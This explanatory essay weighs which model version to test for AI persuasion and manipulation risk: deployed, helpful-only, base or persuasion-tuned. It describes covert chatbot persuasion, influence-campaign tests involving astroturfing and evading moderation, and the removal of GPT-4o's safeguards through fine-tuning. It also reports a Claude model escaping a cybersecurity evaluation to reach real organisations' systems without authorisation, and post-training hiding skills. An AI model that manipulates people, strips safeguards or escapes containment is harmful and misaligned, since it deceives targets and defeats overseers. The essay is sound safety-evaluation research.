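Supporters of testing the deployed model also argue that nobody has yet seen AI persuade people as strongly outside the laboratory as it does in experiments. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters. They also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, though donors were giving away parts of a £1 bonus. Even so, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. He gives more weight to how little influence is visible outside the laboratory than to the experiments. Simon, in *AI is persuasive,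 but that's not the real problem for democracy*, similarly argues that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future.

These judgements rest on seeing no effects, and effects are easy to miss. A field experiment gives firmer evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

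Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the gap between its effect and that of the open conversation. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one of the assigned arguments by 51 percentage points, and dividing the overall effect by that increase gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those who did. This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, presumably because a passing remark is much weaker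 than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

In a separate experiment where people discussed basic income directly with the two underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, the models shifted attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The models could persuade people, but the conditions of ordinary use kept that ability from having much effect, which is probably the best evidence for testing models as people actually use them. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it by sending the same prompts over time.

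One reply is that the covert instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. Another is that even a small shift could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Linch adds that laboratory tests may understate what models can do. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contractors rated written arguments while the Reddit figure reflects users who said they had changed their minds. But the accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Real manipulators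 can do the same, but most ethics boards would not allow it in an experiment.

The field experiment is more reassuring about a company that secretly biases a general assistant than about someone running fake accounts. The company has to wait for users to bring up a relevant subject, while someone running fake accounts can choose the subject, the audience and the moment. Low exposure therefore protects people much less from fake accounts. Both are still limited by how long persuasion lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

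### What a refusal leaves open

The main objection to relying on the deployed model is that a refusal says nothing about what the weights can do. Kowal and colleagues demonstrated this themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards and ran the same test again. The original model had refused between 9% and 39% of requests, depending on the type of harm, and the retrained one refused between 0% and 2%. The ability to write such arguments had been there all along. (How persuasive they were is another matter, since the test counts only attempts.)

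Defenders can accept the objection and claim only that a model is unlikely to manipulate people who reach it through the developer's own service with the current safeguards in place, even if it is capable of doing so. For a closed model with well-guarded weights, this claim covers nearly everyone who will ever talk to it. It does not cover people who hold the weights and can retrain them, and if the weights are published, it leaves out a large share of users from the first day.

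Even the smaller claim requires testing more than the chat app. Kowal and colleagues didn't have GPT-4o's weights, but they retrained it through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, using a method that got past the company's checks on training data. "The developer's own service" therefore includes fine-tuning, access for software developers, every reasoning setting, and system prompts written by businesses with their own aims. A developer that wants to rely on testing the deployed model has to test all of these against people trying to get around the safeguards.

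Even then, the developer won't know how much depends on the safeguards. If someone later finds a way past a refusal, the developer will know that the safeguard failed but not how persuasive the model is without it.

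## The case for testing a version without safety training

A finished model's score on a task is roughly the share of attempts it doesn't refuse, multiplied by its average score on those attempts. Testing the finished model measures only the product, so a score near zero could mean either that the model is weak or that it is capable but refuses.

Testing a helpful-only model isolates the second factor. Advocates would measure capability this way and measure the safeguards separately on the finished product. The capability result stays valid when the safeguards change, as they did between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It also estimates what someone would get from a reliable jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.

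### Anthropic's influence campaign test

The clearest example is a test that Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic ran it on a helpful-only version to measure "raw capability rather than the effect of safeguards". The test takes place on simulated platforms, where moderators and opponents obstruct the model. One scenario, on voter suppression, calls for astroturfing, or passing off a coordinated campaign as the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Another, on polarisation, calls for emotional messages tailored to each culture.

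The first version of the test had 70 success criteria per scenario. Anthropic gives two examples in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8: posting at realistic times for an account's supposed location and revising content in response to engagement data. The model ran each scenario nine times, three times at each of three levels of platform resistance, and its score was the average share of criteria it met.

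Anthropic made the test harder for Claude Opus 5 in July. The model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address to create an account. It could read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. The difficulty levels now varied the number of fake personas and platforms and the length of the campaign. The published score became the median of eight attempts at the hardest level, out of 32 points.

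| Helpful-only model | Scoring | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Share of 70 criteria | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of 70 criteria | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Points out of 32 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
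| Claude Opus 5 | Points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The two scales aren't comparable. Opus 4.8 did better at voter suppression on the first scale and at polarisation on the second, so which scenarios are harder depends partly on the rubric.

Anthropic said in its April 2026 election update that, without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. "More than half" appears to be an average over the two scenarios. In these figures, Mythos Preview averaged about 51% and Opus 4.7 about 52%, but both scored below half on polarisation. The fully trained Mythos Preview scored near 0% because it generally refused at the start.

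Comparing Mythos Preview's two scores gives a rough idea of how much its safeguards help. If the safeguards failed at random one time in ten, the average completion rate for voter suppression would be about 6%. But an operator who found a jailbreak that worked every time would get close to the helpful-only score of 59.5%, so that score is the relevant one for that operator.

### How close the scores are to Anthropic's threshold

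Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 set no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for harmful manipulation from its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework covers the company's legal obligations in places such as the EU and California. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

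In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model was at or near the maximum the test could measure, so the test no longer distinguished well between levels of ability near the threshold. And Claude simulated the targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

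Both reasons are sound, but the scale is hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5, which scored 26.0 on polarisation, was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points more on that scenario (though 6 points more on voter suppression) and fell in the Tier 2 range. Either a few points near the top represent a large gain in ability, or one of the two judgements was wrong.

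Anthropic was more cautious about a similar doubt in biology. It couldn't say with full confidence whether Opus 5 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied protections as if the model had. For manipulation, it said it would keep improving its safeguards while it built a more realistic test. It would be more consistent to treat Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model until a better test shows otherwise. Anthropic could still release a finished model that refuses the tasks, but it would have reason to guard the weights more closely and watch harder for jailbreaks.

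Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable on the campaign test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. It also reported in the same card that the version with safety training had got worse at handling long conversations about influence operations. A developer that tested only one version would have missed either the increase in ability or the weakened safeguard.

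### Reporting both results

FAR.AI, the group behind the Attempt to Persuade Eval, makes the general argument in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written when o1 and Claude 3.5 were current. It asks companies to publish test results from before and after they add safety measures (mitigations). The earlier results show how much harm could result if someone jailbroke the model, fine-tuned it or stole an unprotected version. The later results show whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them. A model may look safe only because it is weak, in which case its apparent safety doesn't show whether the same safeguards would work on a stronger successor.

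FAR.AI illustrated this with chemical weapons. It measured knowledge with a set of chemistry questions, then turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. It set the line between high and low at 60% accuracy for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and stressed that both numbers were arbitrary. Applied to persuasion, the four possible combinations would justify roughly the following:

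| Ability without safeguards | Compliance of the finished model | What the pair of results would justify |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Release through the developer's own service, with well-guarded weights and continued testing for jailbreaks. No publication of the weights. |
| High | High | No release until the safeguards improve. |
| Low | Low | Wide release, perhaps including the weights. |
| Low | High | Release with some caution, and better safeguards before a stronger model follows. |

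FAR.AI found examples of three of these. OpenAI's o1 scored between 70% and 75% on chemistry and complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, so it seemed suitable for release as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure. GPT-4o scored about the same but complied with half of the requests, which FAR.AI called a serious concern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) scored below the knowledge threshold and rarely complied, so even broader access might be safe.

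None of the four models combined low ability with high compliance, but Gemini 3 Pro came close in persuasion. It scored well below Google's alert threshold for manipulation, yet it complied with almost every harmful request in FAR.AI's later test. The example is imperfect because Google's published score is for the finished model. Low ability with high compliance is more worrying in persuasion than in chemistry, because a nerve agent recipe that doesn't work harms few people, while a mediocre argument for terrorism may still convince some readers. A low score is therefore less reassuring on a persuasion test than on a chemistry test.

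FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used chemistry questions innocuous enough for finished models to answer. Finding a substitute is even easier for persuasion, because most finished models will readily argue for an ordinary policy. A developer may not need a helpful-only model to measure how persuasive a model's honest arguments are. It does need one to study the behaviors that safety training discourages and that a manipulator would most want from a model, such as lying about its identity, inventing evidence or running a network of fake accounts.

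Recording a finished model's refusal of the campaign task is not enough to measure its safeguards. The task is an open request for voter suppression, but a real operator could ask for the pieces one at a time, each with an innocent explanation. Anthropic tests for this separately, using simulated users who follow the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time, which is good but well short of refusing nearly everything. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes real influence operations among the misuse of its released models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

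FAR.AI also wants government safety institutes to have access to models without mitigations, so that they can check companies' claims. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by giving outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. External testers of Mythos Preview agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model still needed substantial human direction.

### What a campaign score leaves out

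A model's campaign score can rise without any gain in persuasiveness. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview by 13 or 14 percentage points in both scenarios, although the quality of its posts was about the same. Anthropic traced the improvement mainly to how the model dealt with suspensions and avoided detection.

One reply is that logistics may be the limiting factor in influence operations. A person can write a plausible post in a minute, but running hundreds of accounts for weeks without losing them takes a staff. A model that replaces the staff lets more groups run campaigns and makes larger campaigns possible. This is a good reason to keep the test, but measuring efficacy is still necessary, because more campaigns do little harm if they persuade no one. The campaign score would be more informative alongside a study of how the same helpful-only model affects real people.

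Another problem is that a helpful-only model is still an assistant. Anthropic says it makes these versions by removing safeguards from the current model, so they presumably keep the rest of its post-training and any distortion that training causes in how the model predicts people.

How well a helpful-only model represents the risk depends on the attacker. Someone who jailbreaks the public product gets the assistant with the effects of its post-training, so the helpful-only model is close to the right one to test. If attackers have the weights, they can train the model further, and the helpful-only score is a lower bound on how persuasive or manipulative they could make it.

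### The risks of making and testing it

Testing a helpful-only model requires the developer to create a risk, because anyone who gets access to the model could misuse it as it is. An outsider could steal it, and an employee could misuse it just by sending it requests.

Storing a version without safety training probably adds only a modest risk of theft for a company that already stores the finished model, because a thief could remove the finished model's safeguards by retraining it, as the FAR.AI researchers did with GPT-4o. Misuse by insiders is more of a new risk, because insiders who can only send prompts to the finished model would have to get past its refusals. A developer can reduce this risk by giving few people access, logging every request and keeping no more copies than it needs.

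The test environment can also fail to contain the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A similar failure in a campaign test could expose real voters to propaganda.

Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, and it also considers the model's welfare. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos Preview about helpful-only versions, the model's answers expressed little concern and described such versions as important for safety, but suggested research into whether they have welfare problems of their own.

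Persuasion tests with real people are harder to justify, because the participants would be the model's targets and any harm would happen to them. Anthropic has given participants an unprotected model before, but as its users. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

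Developers could copy the biology trial more directly by making the participants the operators. One group would use a helpful-only model to plan and run a campaign on the simulated platforms, and another would plan and run one without it. This would show how much the model adds to what people can already do. It would also show how much human direction the model needs, which is part of Anthropic's definition of Tier 2. To measure efficacy, researchers could have the helpful-only model promote fictional products or argue about mild policy questions, as Google DeepMind did with a finished model. They could screen its messages before participants saw them and explain the deception afterwards.

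No ethical experiment is likely to cover all of Tier 2. Tier 2 includes exploiting trust and changing someone's beliefs over a long period without their awareness, but informed consent normally requires telling people what researchers will do to them. The eight-week study of covert persuasion about basic income shows that researchers can test a mild version. An ethics board that approved that study would have much more trouble approving one in which a model without safety training befriends people to exploit them.

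## The case for testing the base model

Post-training may hide skills as well as add refusals. The 2024 forum post *Run evals on base models too* made this argument about dangerous capabilities in general. It raised the concern that Google DeepMind ran its capability tests only on post-trained models, and argued that training on feedback can teach a model to stop displaying a skill without removing it.

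The post gives the example of a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and punish it whenever it wins. It learns to lose to everybody, so its rating falls far below that of the version before this training. But to lose narrowly to both a beginner and a strong player, it has to understand the position and choose moves that suit the opponent. It still uses most of its chess knowledge, and could even be better than any human. Testing the earlier version would expose the false drop in rating. The author had no remedy if the same training also improved the program's chess while concealing the improvement, because the earlier version's rating would then be too low as well.

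### From chess to people

Applied to persuasion, the argument starts from what pretraining teaches. The text includes con artists, preachers, salespeople, and people describing how somebody fooled them, and the model has to predict all of them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a mixture:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

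Here *u* is the next thing someone says, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the speaker's state, such as their mood, beliefs and goals. The term *p*(*z* | *c*) is a guess about what kind of person is talking, based only on the conversation, and would be very useful to a manipulator.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to the Assistant. When the researchers shifted the matching base models' internal activity in that direction, the base models began to write as helpful human types, which suggests that the Assistant developed from characters the base model already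 had. Anthropic warns in its summary of the persona selection model that longer and heavier post-training could make models less like characters, so this account may become less accurate.

One weakness of the adaptation is that training a model to speak as one character doesn't necessarily stop it from recognising others. An assistant that always uses the same polite voice could still judge its users very well. Early users of GPT-4's base model reported that it identified Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, from a draft he was working on. *Truesight*, which proposes a benchmark for this skill, suggests that later training suppresses such guesses even when the model could still make them. If so, the suppression is closer to a refusal than to a loss of knowledge, and a helpful-only model might still make some of these guesses.

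### Greenblatt's reply

In a reply to the post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the chess example gets the usual incentives backwards. Companies want their models to be good at programming and acting as agents, so post-training improves those skills. A model may refuse or hold back on plainly harmful tasks, but he expected a small amount of fine-tuning to fix that. He also expected base models to do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with a lot of prompting. He recommended testing a helpful-only model instead. The post's author agreed that such a model would score higher than the base model, possibly much higher, but was uneasy about anyone training one.

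In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, system administration and question answering. With the same simple agent program, the base model completed 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release completed 30%. METR's own improvements to tools and prompts raised the release's score to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the base model, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompts and thought more work would probably have helped.

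This result is now mostly outdated. Newer base models have been trained on far more examples of assistants at work, which should make them easier to direct, but post-training has also grown, which should widen the gap between base and post-trained models again. None of METR's tasks involved persuasion.

Greenblatt's reply applies to Anthropic's influence campaign test, which a base model would almost certainly fail, but it applies less well to predicting people. Developers reward a model for working code, but they don't usually reward it for guessing what a bored or gullible person will say next. Training on human preferences does reward a model for guessing what raters like, which is a narrow version of the same skill. The evidence so far is mixed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that base models were better at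 predicting people in repeated games and worse in single-round ones.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Greenblatt is probably right that a base model is a poor persuader as it stands, but it could still be the best version for measuring one component of persuasion.

### How to test a base model

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a skill learned in pretraining should show up best in the format the model learned it from. Chess skill should show up best in the standard notation for recording games, and skill at dealing with people in transcripts, letters and forum threads that contain no instructions to an assistant.

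The most direct test is to have the base model predict a person's next response. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules of a game and the dialogue so far, followed by an unfinished line of code that only a decision could complete. They took the model's probability for each possible decision and rescaled these to add up to 1. For example, if "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the prediction is a 60% chance of acceptance.

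This works only when most of the probability falls on valid answers. When the researchers replaced the unfinished code with a looser ending such as "Answer:", the share on valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Rescaling would still produce a percentage, but it would be based on that small share. The share fell because the looser ending no longer strongly indicated that the next word would be a decision. A careless tester could easily mistake this for a lack of knowledge about people, which the base model still had.

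The same problem appears with longer replies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well versions of Llama 3 8B predicted what real users typed to chatbots. It used perplexity, the exponential of the average −log *p* per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. On conversations from a dataset used only for testing, and given a short description of the user's goal, the base model scored 41 and the assistant 36, so the base model was slightly worse. A version trained to play the user scored 7, and this training worked better when it started from the base model than from the assistant. The training took about nine and a half days on four graphics processors.

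Kang and colleagues gave base models each dialogue in its natural layout and found that they were the better predictors. The difference may come from the prompts. Either way, a fair test of a base model probably needs some light training as well as a good format. A tester also has to describe the person in enough detail, because a few traits such as age and occupation fit many people. Kang and colleagues recommend using samples of the person's own conversation or a long life story.

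A base model could also score candidate messages. The tester would add each message to the transcript, record the probability the base model assigns to the other person agreeing next, and keep the message with the highest probability. The base model doesn't have to pursue a goal in this setup, so its weakness as an agent matters less. A developer could have a helpful-only model write twenty messages, let the base model and the helpful-only model each choose one, and show both choices to real participants. If the base model's choices persuaded more people, that would show it contains useful information about persuasion that the helpful-only model did not use.

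Two of the weaknesses that Kang and colleagues describe would affect such scores. Pretraining text records what people say about their actions, and people often don't do what they say they will. Moving the story forward and asking what the person did is therefore safer than asking what they intend to do. Models also have trouble leaving out knowledge that a particular person wouldn't have. A simulated target may therefore see through a lie that would fool the real person, so the scores could understate how well deception works.

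The base model can also write the persuader's side of a transcript. The tester might introduce the text as a record of an unusually successful fundraiser and have the model continue it. Over a long conversation, base models tend to wander off the subject and lose track of what a speaker wants. Kang and colleagues reduce this with a "tandem", in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. They tested this on the user's side of service dialogues, measuring how much sequences of three conversational moves differed from human ones, with 0 meaning identical patterns. The tandem scored 0.28, and base models alone scored about 0.33. For a manipulation test, the assistant model would have to be helpful-only, since an ordinary one might reject the most manipulative replies.

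### Hidden intentions

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives an example of information that a model contains but does not output when asked. Amram gave the assistant version of Olmo 3 7B a hidden system prompt telling it that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier hands over $20 too much. Amram filtered out every answer that visibly hinted at the prompt.

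He next put each answer into two plain transcripts and had the base model calculate how likely it was in each. One began with a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other with a neutral description. The score for an answer *x* is

Λ(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | harmful description) − log *P*(*x* | neutral description)

A score of 0.7 means that the answer is about twice as likely under the harmful description, since *e*^0.7 ≈ 2. A single answer reveals little, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The total was higher for a set from the secretly harmful model than for a set from the ordinary one about 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. He also showed GPT-4.1 the same answers and asked it directly which prompt had produced each one. GPT-4.1 scored 48%, and the Olmo assistant that had written the answers scored 36%.

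This supports the claim that asking an assistant what it knows can badly underestimate its knowledge. It is weaker evidence for testing the base model, because the comparison changes both the method and the version. When the Olmo assistant scored its own answers by likelihood, using the real system prompts, it did better than the base model, so much of the gap comes from reading probabilities instead of asking a question. A comparison across model families better isolates the effect of the version. The Qwen2.5 base model reached 82% on Olmo's answers, while Qwen's assistant, which also scored by likelihood and had the exact prompts, reached only 61%.

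The base model's advantage was small in one test, where the models had written number sequences after a prompt to love either owls or eagles. Direct questions worked nearly as well as the base model's scores (77% against 84%). The method also needs a specific suspicion to test, because using a vague description, "The assistant has a hidden intention", mostly detected that there was some system prompt. Amram used only 7-billion-parameter models, whose intentions came from a prompt rather than from training. The hidden intentions also belonged to a chatbot, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how well a base model can judge a person.

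### How "base" is a base model?

Testing a base model does not fully avoid refusals. In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text older than ChatGPT and still refused about half, so chatbot transcripts in the training data can't fully explain the refusals. People also refuse requests in ordinary text. *MLLMEraser* (2025) gives an example closer to persuasion, in which the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B refused to write a false product review meant to mislead customers.

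Developers can also include safety training in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in one variant. If large developers do this, their base models will already have had safety training. Testers can easily avoid some refusals by having the model continue a swindler's diary rather than a transcript labelled "assistant", where a refusal is more likely.

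The wider problem is that assistant-style text now appears throughout the training data. The midtraining mix that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, the base model in Amram's main experiments, was about 6% instruction data and 8% worked reasoning, some of it written by Gemini and Qwen models. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrains small models only on instructions and answers, using up to 300 billion tokens. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and notes that nobody can rule out that Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' output.

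Some contamination of the pretraining text with assistant transcripts may do little harm. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where small open models learned to deny being conscious. OLMo 2's pretraining text includes assistant transcripts, but the standard denial was almost absent from it and common in the later fine-tuning data. Talking in the first person as an AI became the model's default only with fine-tuning. In the same study, removing the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak moved the fine-tuned models a long way back towards base-model behaviour. Outsiders who can't get a base model could try this as a rough substitute if the company lets them send plain text. It would probably recover only part of the difference, because the base models tested by Shapira and colleagues still predicted people better in repeated games when both versions received plain text.

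A better option for developers is to test a checkpoint from before midtraining. The Olmo team has published one. Such a checkpoint would be harder to prompt than the finished base model, but it would have been trained on much less text that developers chose to prepare it for use as an assistant.

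## The case for testing a version trained to persuade

Someone who obtains a model's weights can train it further for their own purposes, such as selling supplements or turning voters against a candidate. Experiments have found that extra training can make a model more persuasive. Supporters of testing a persuasion-tuned model therefore want to estimate how persuasive a capable adversary could make the model. Testing a helpful-only model can't provide that estimate, because its developer has left out the refusals without adding any persuasive skill.

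### OpenAI's commitment and Steven Adler's doubts

Steven Adler, who helped lead OpenAI's work on dangerous-capability tests before leaving the company, makes the general argument in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wants companies to test "task-specific" versions, trained to see how far one dangerous ability, such as designing bioweapons, can be pushed. He argues that companies that skip this step are underestimating their models' risks.

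Adler credited only OpenAI with a commitment to do this. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test base models with carefully written prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". Persuasion was one of the framework's four risks, so the promise, read literally, covered both a base model and a version trained to persuade. Adler couldn't tell from OpenAI's public reports whether the company was keeping its promise. The persuasion results support his doubt, because the unprotected models in OpenAI's system cards from this period were helpful-only variants.

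One commenter on Adler's post had worked on early capability tests in 2022 and had warned colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" if it never included fine-tuning. A weak test can do harm if a company uses the result to justify a risky release. Another commenter objected that the most capable version doesn't yet exist when a company releases a model, partly because outsiders keep building better tools around it. Someone conceded this in reply, but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

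Adler made a related point about tools in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed tests because it misplaced brackets in structured output. The low score might reassure a developer, but anyone could fix the problem with a little extra software. He thinks a test should reflect what people can easily add to a model.

In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed the commitment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do "if the weights will be released". For other models, it calls for testing a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. Quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether these tests are necessary, and thought it better to drop a promise than to keep it and ignore it. But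 he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. The same update removed persuasion from the framework, so OpenAI no longer had any commitment there to test a persuasion-tuned model, even if it planned to release the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Four months later, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which met the new framework's condition for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this for the larger model. They criticise the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, because it covers only the released version.

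The researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. The researchers started from a near-final post-trained checkpoint, which is close to what a downloader would get, and used OpenAI's best training methods. They first reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then trained it for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately for cybersecurity, on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

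The biology results show how much the choice of version can matter. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

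The study did not include persuasion, which was not among the three risks that OpenAI still tracked. Wallace and colleagues tested two of those risks and left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area. OpenAI had a method, a budget and a suitable model for testing persuasion, but no longer had a policy that called for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, a rule that the framework covers harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. That reason is weaker for an open release, because the developer can't recall the weights if the model later proves good at manipulating people.

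It is hard to predict from these results how much an adversary would gain by training a model to persuade. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser better. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and rarely found anything useful online. The original model had also been trained extensively as an agent. Persuasion may leave more room for improvement, since developers seldom reward a model for changing someone's mind. But training on human preferences might already have taught the model much of what works, in which case extra training would add little, as in cybersecurity.

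OpenAI also judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models that were already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk but together add a lot. Adler saw a similar pressure inside OpenAI, where if a rival dropped a guardrail, that became a reason to consider dropping it too. A persuasion test should therefore report how persuasive the retrained model is in absolute terms, as well as how it compares with other open models.

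### Who could retrain which version

An adversary can only retrain a version that they can get, so the right checkpoint to start from depends on the route.

| Route | What the actor gets | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The finished weights, and often the base model | A persuasion-tuned version made from each checkpoint the developer plans to publish |
| Theft | Whatever the thief can reach, perhaps only the deployed weights | A persuasion-tuned version made from the final model |
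| Paid fine-tuning | A retrained copy of the finished model, which stays on the developer's servers | A version tuned for persuasion through the same service |
| Copying through outputs | A different model that imitates the deployed one | Another model trained on the deployed model's replies |
| Insiders | Possibly any checkpoint, including base and helpful-only models | A helpful-only model for staff who can only send prompts, and a persuasion-tuned one for staff who can run training |

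Open release often gives an adversary a choice of starting point, because many developers publish the base model as well as the finished one. An adversary who starts from the base model has to redo the training that makes it a competent assistant. That work could be worthwhile, because Naous and colleagues found that a base model was the better starting point for training a model to imitate users. The same may not be true of a persuader, which also has to pursue a goal. A developer that plans to publish both versions should therefore try training each one to persuade.

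Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, at least in some areas. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of 4 to 8 months, based on outside data.

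AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, so the lag in persuasion could be longer or shorter. There is a little direct evidence from Velez and colleagues, who had people discuss basic income with two models. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, moved attitudes about two thirds as far as the closed one, Claude Sonnet 5. The study covers only one topic and one pair of models, but it suggests that someone who wants a persuasive model to retrain can already download a good one.

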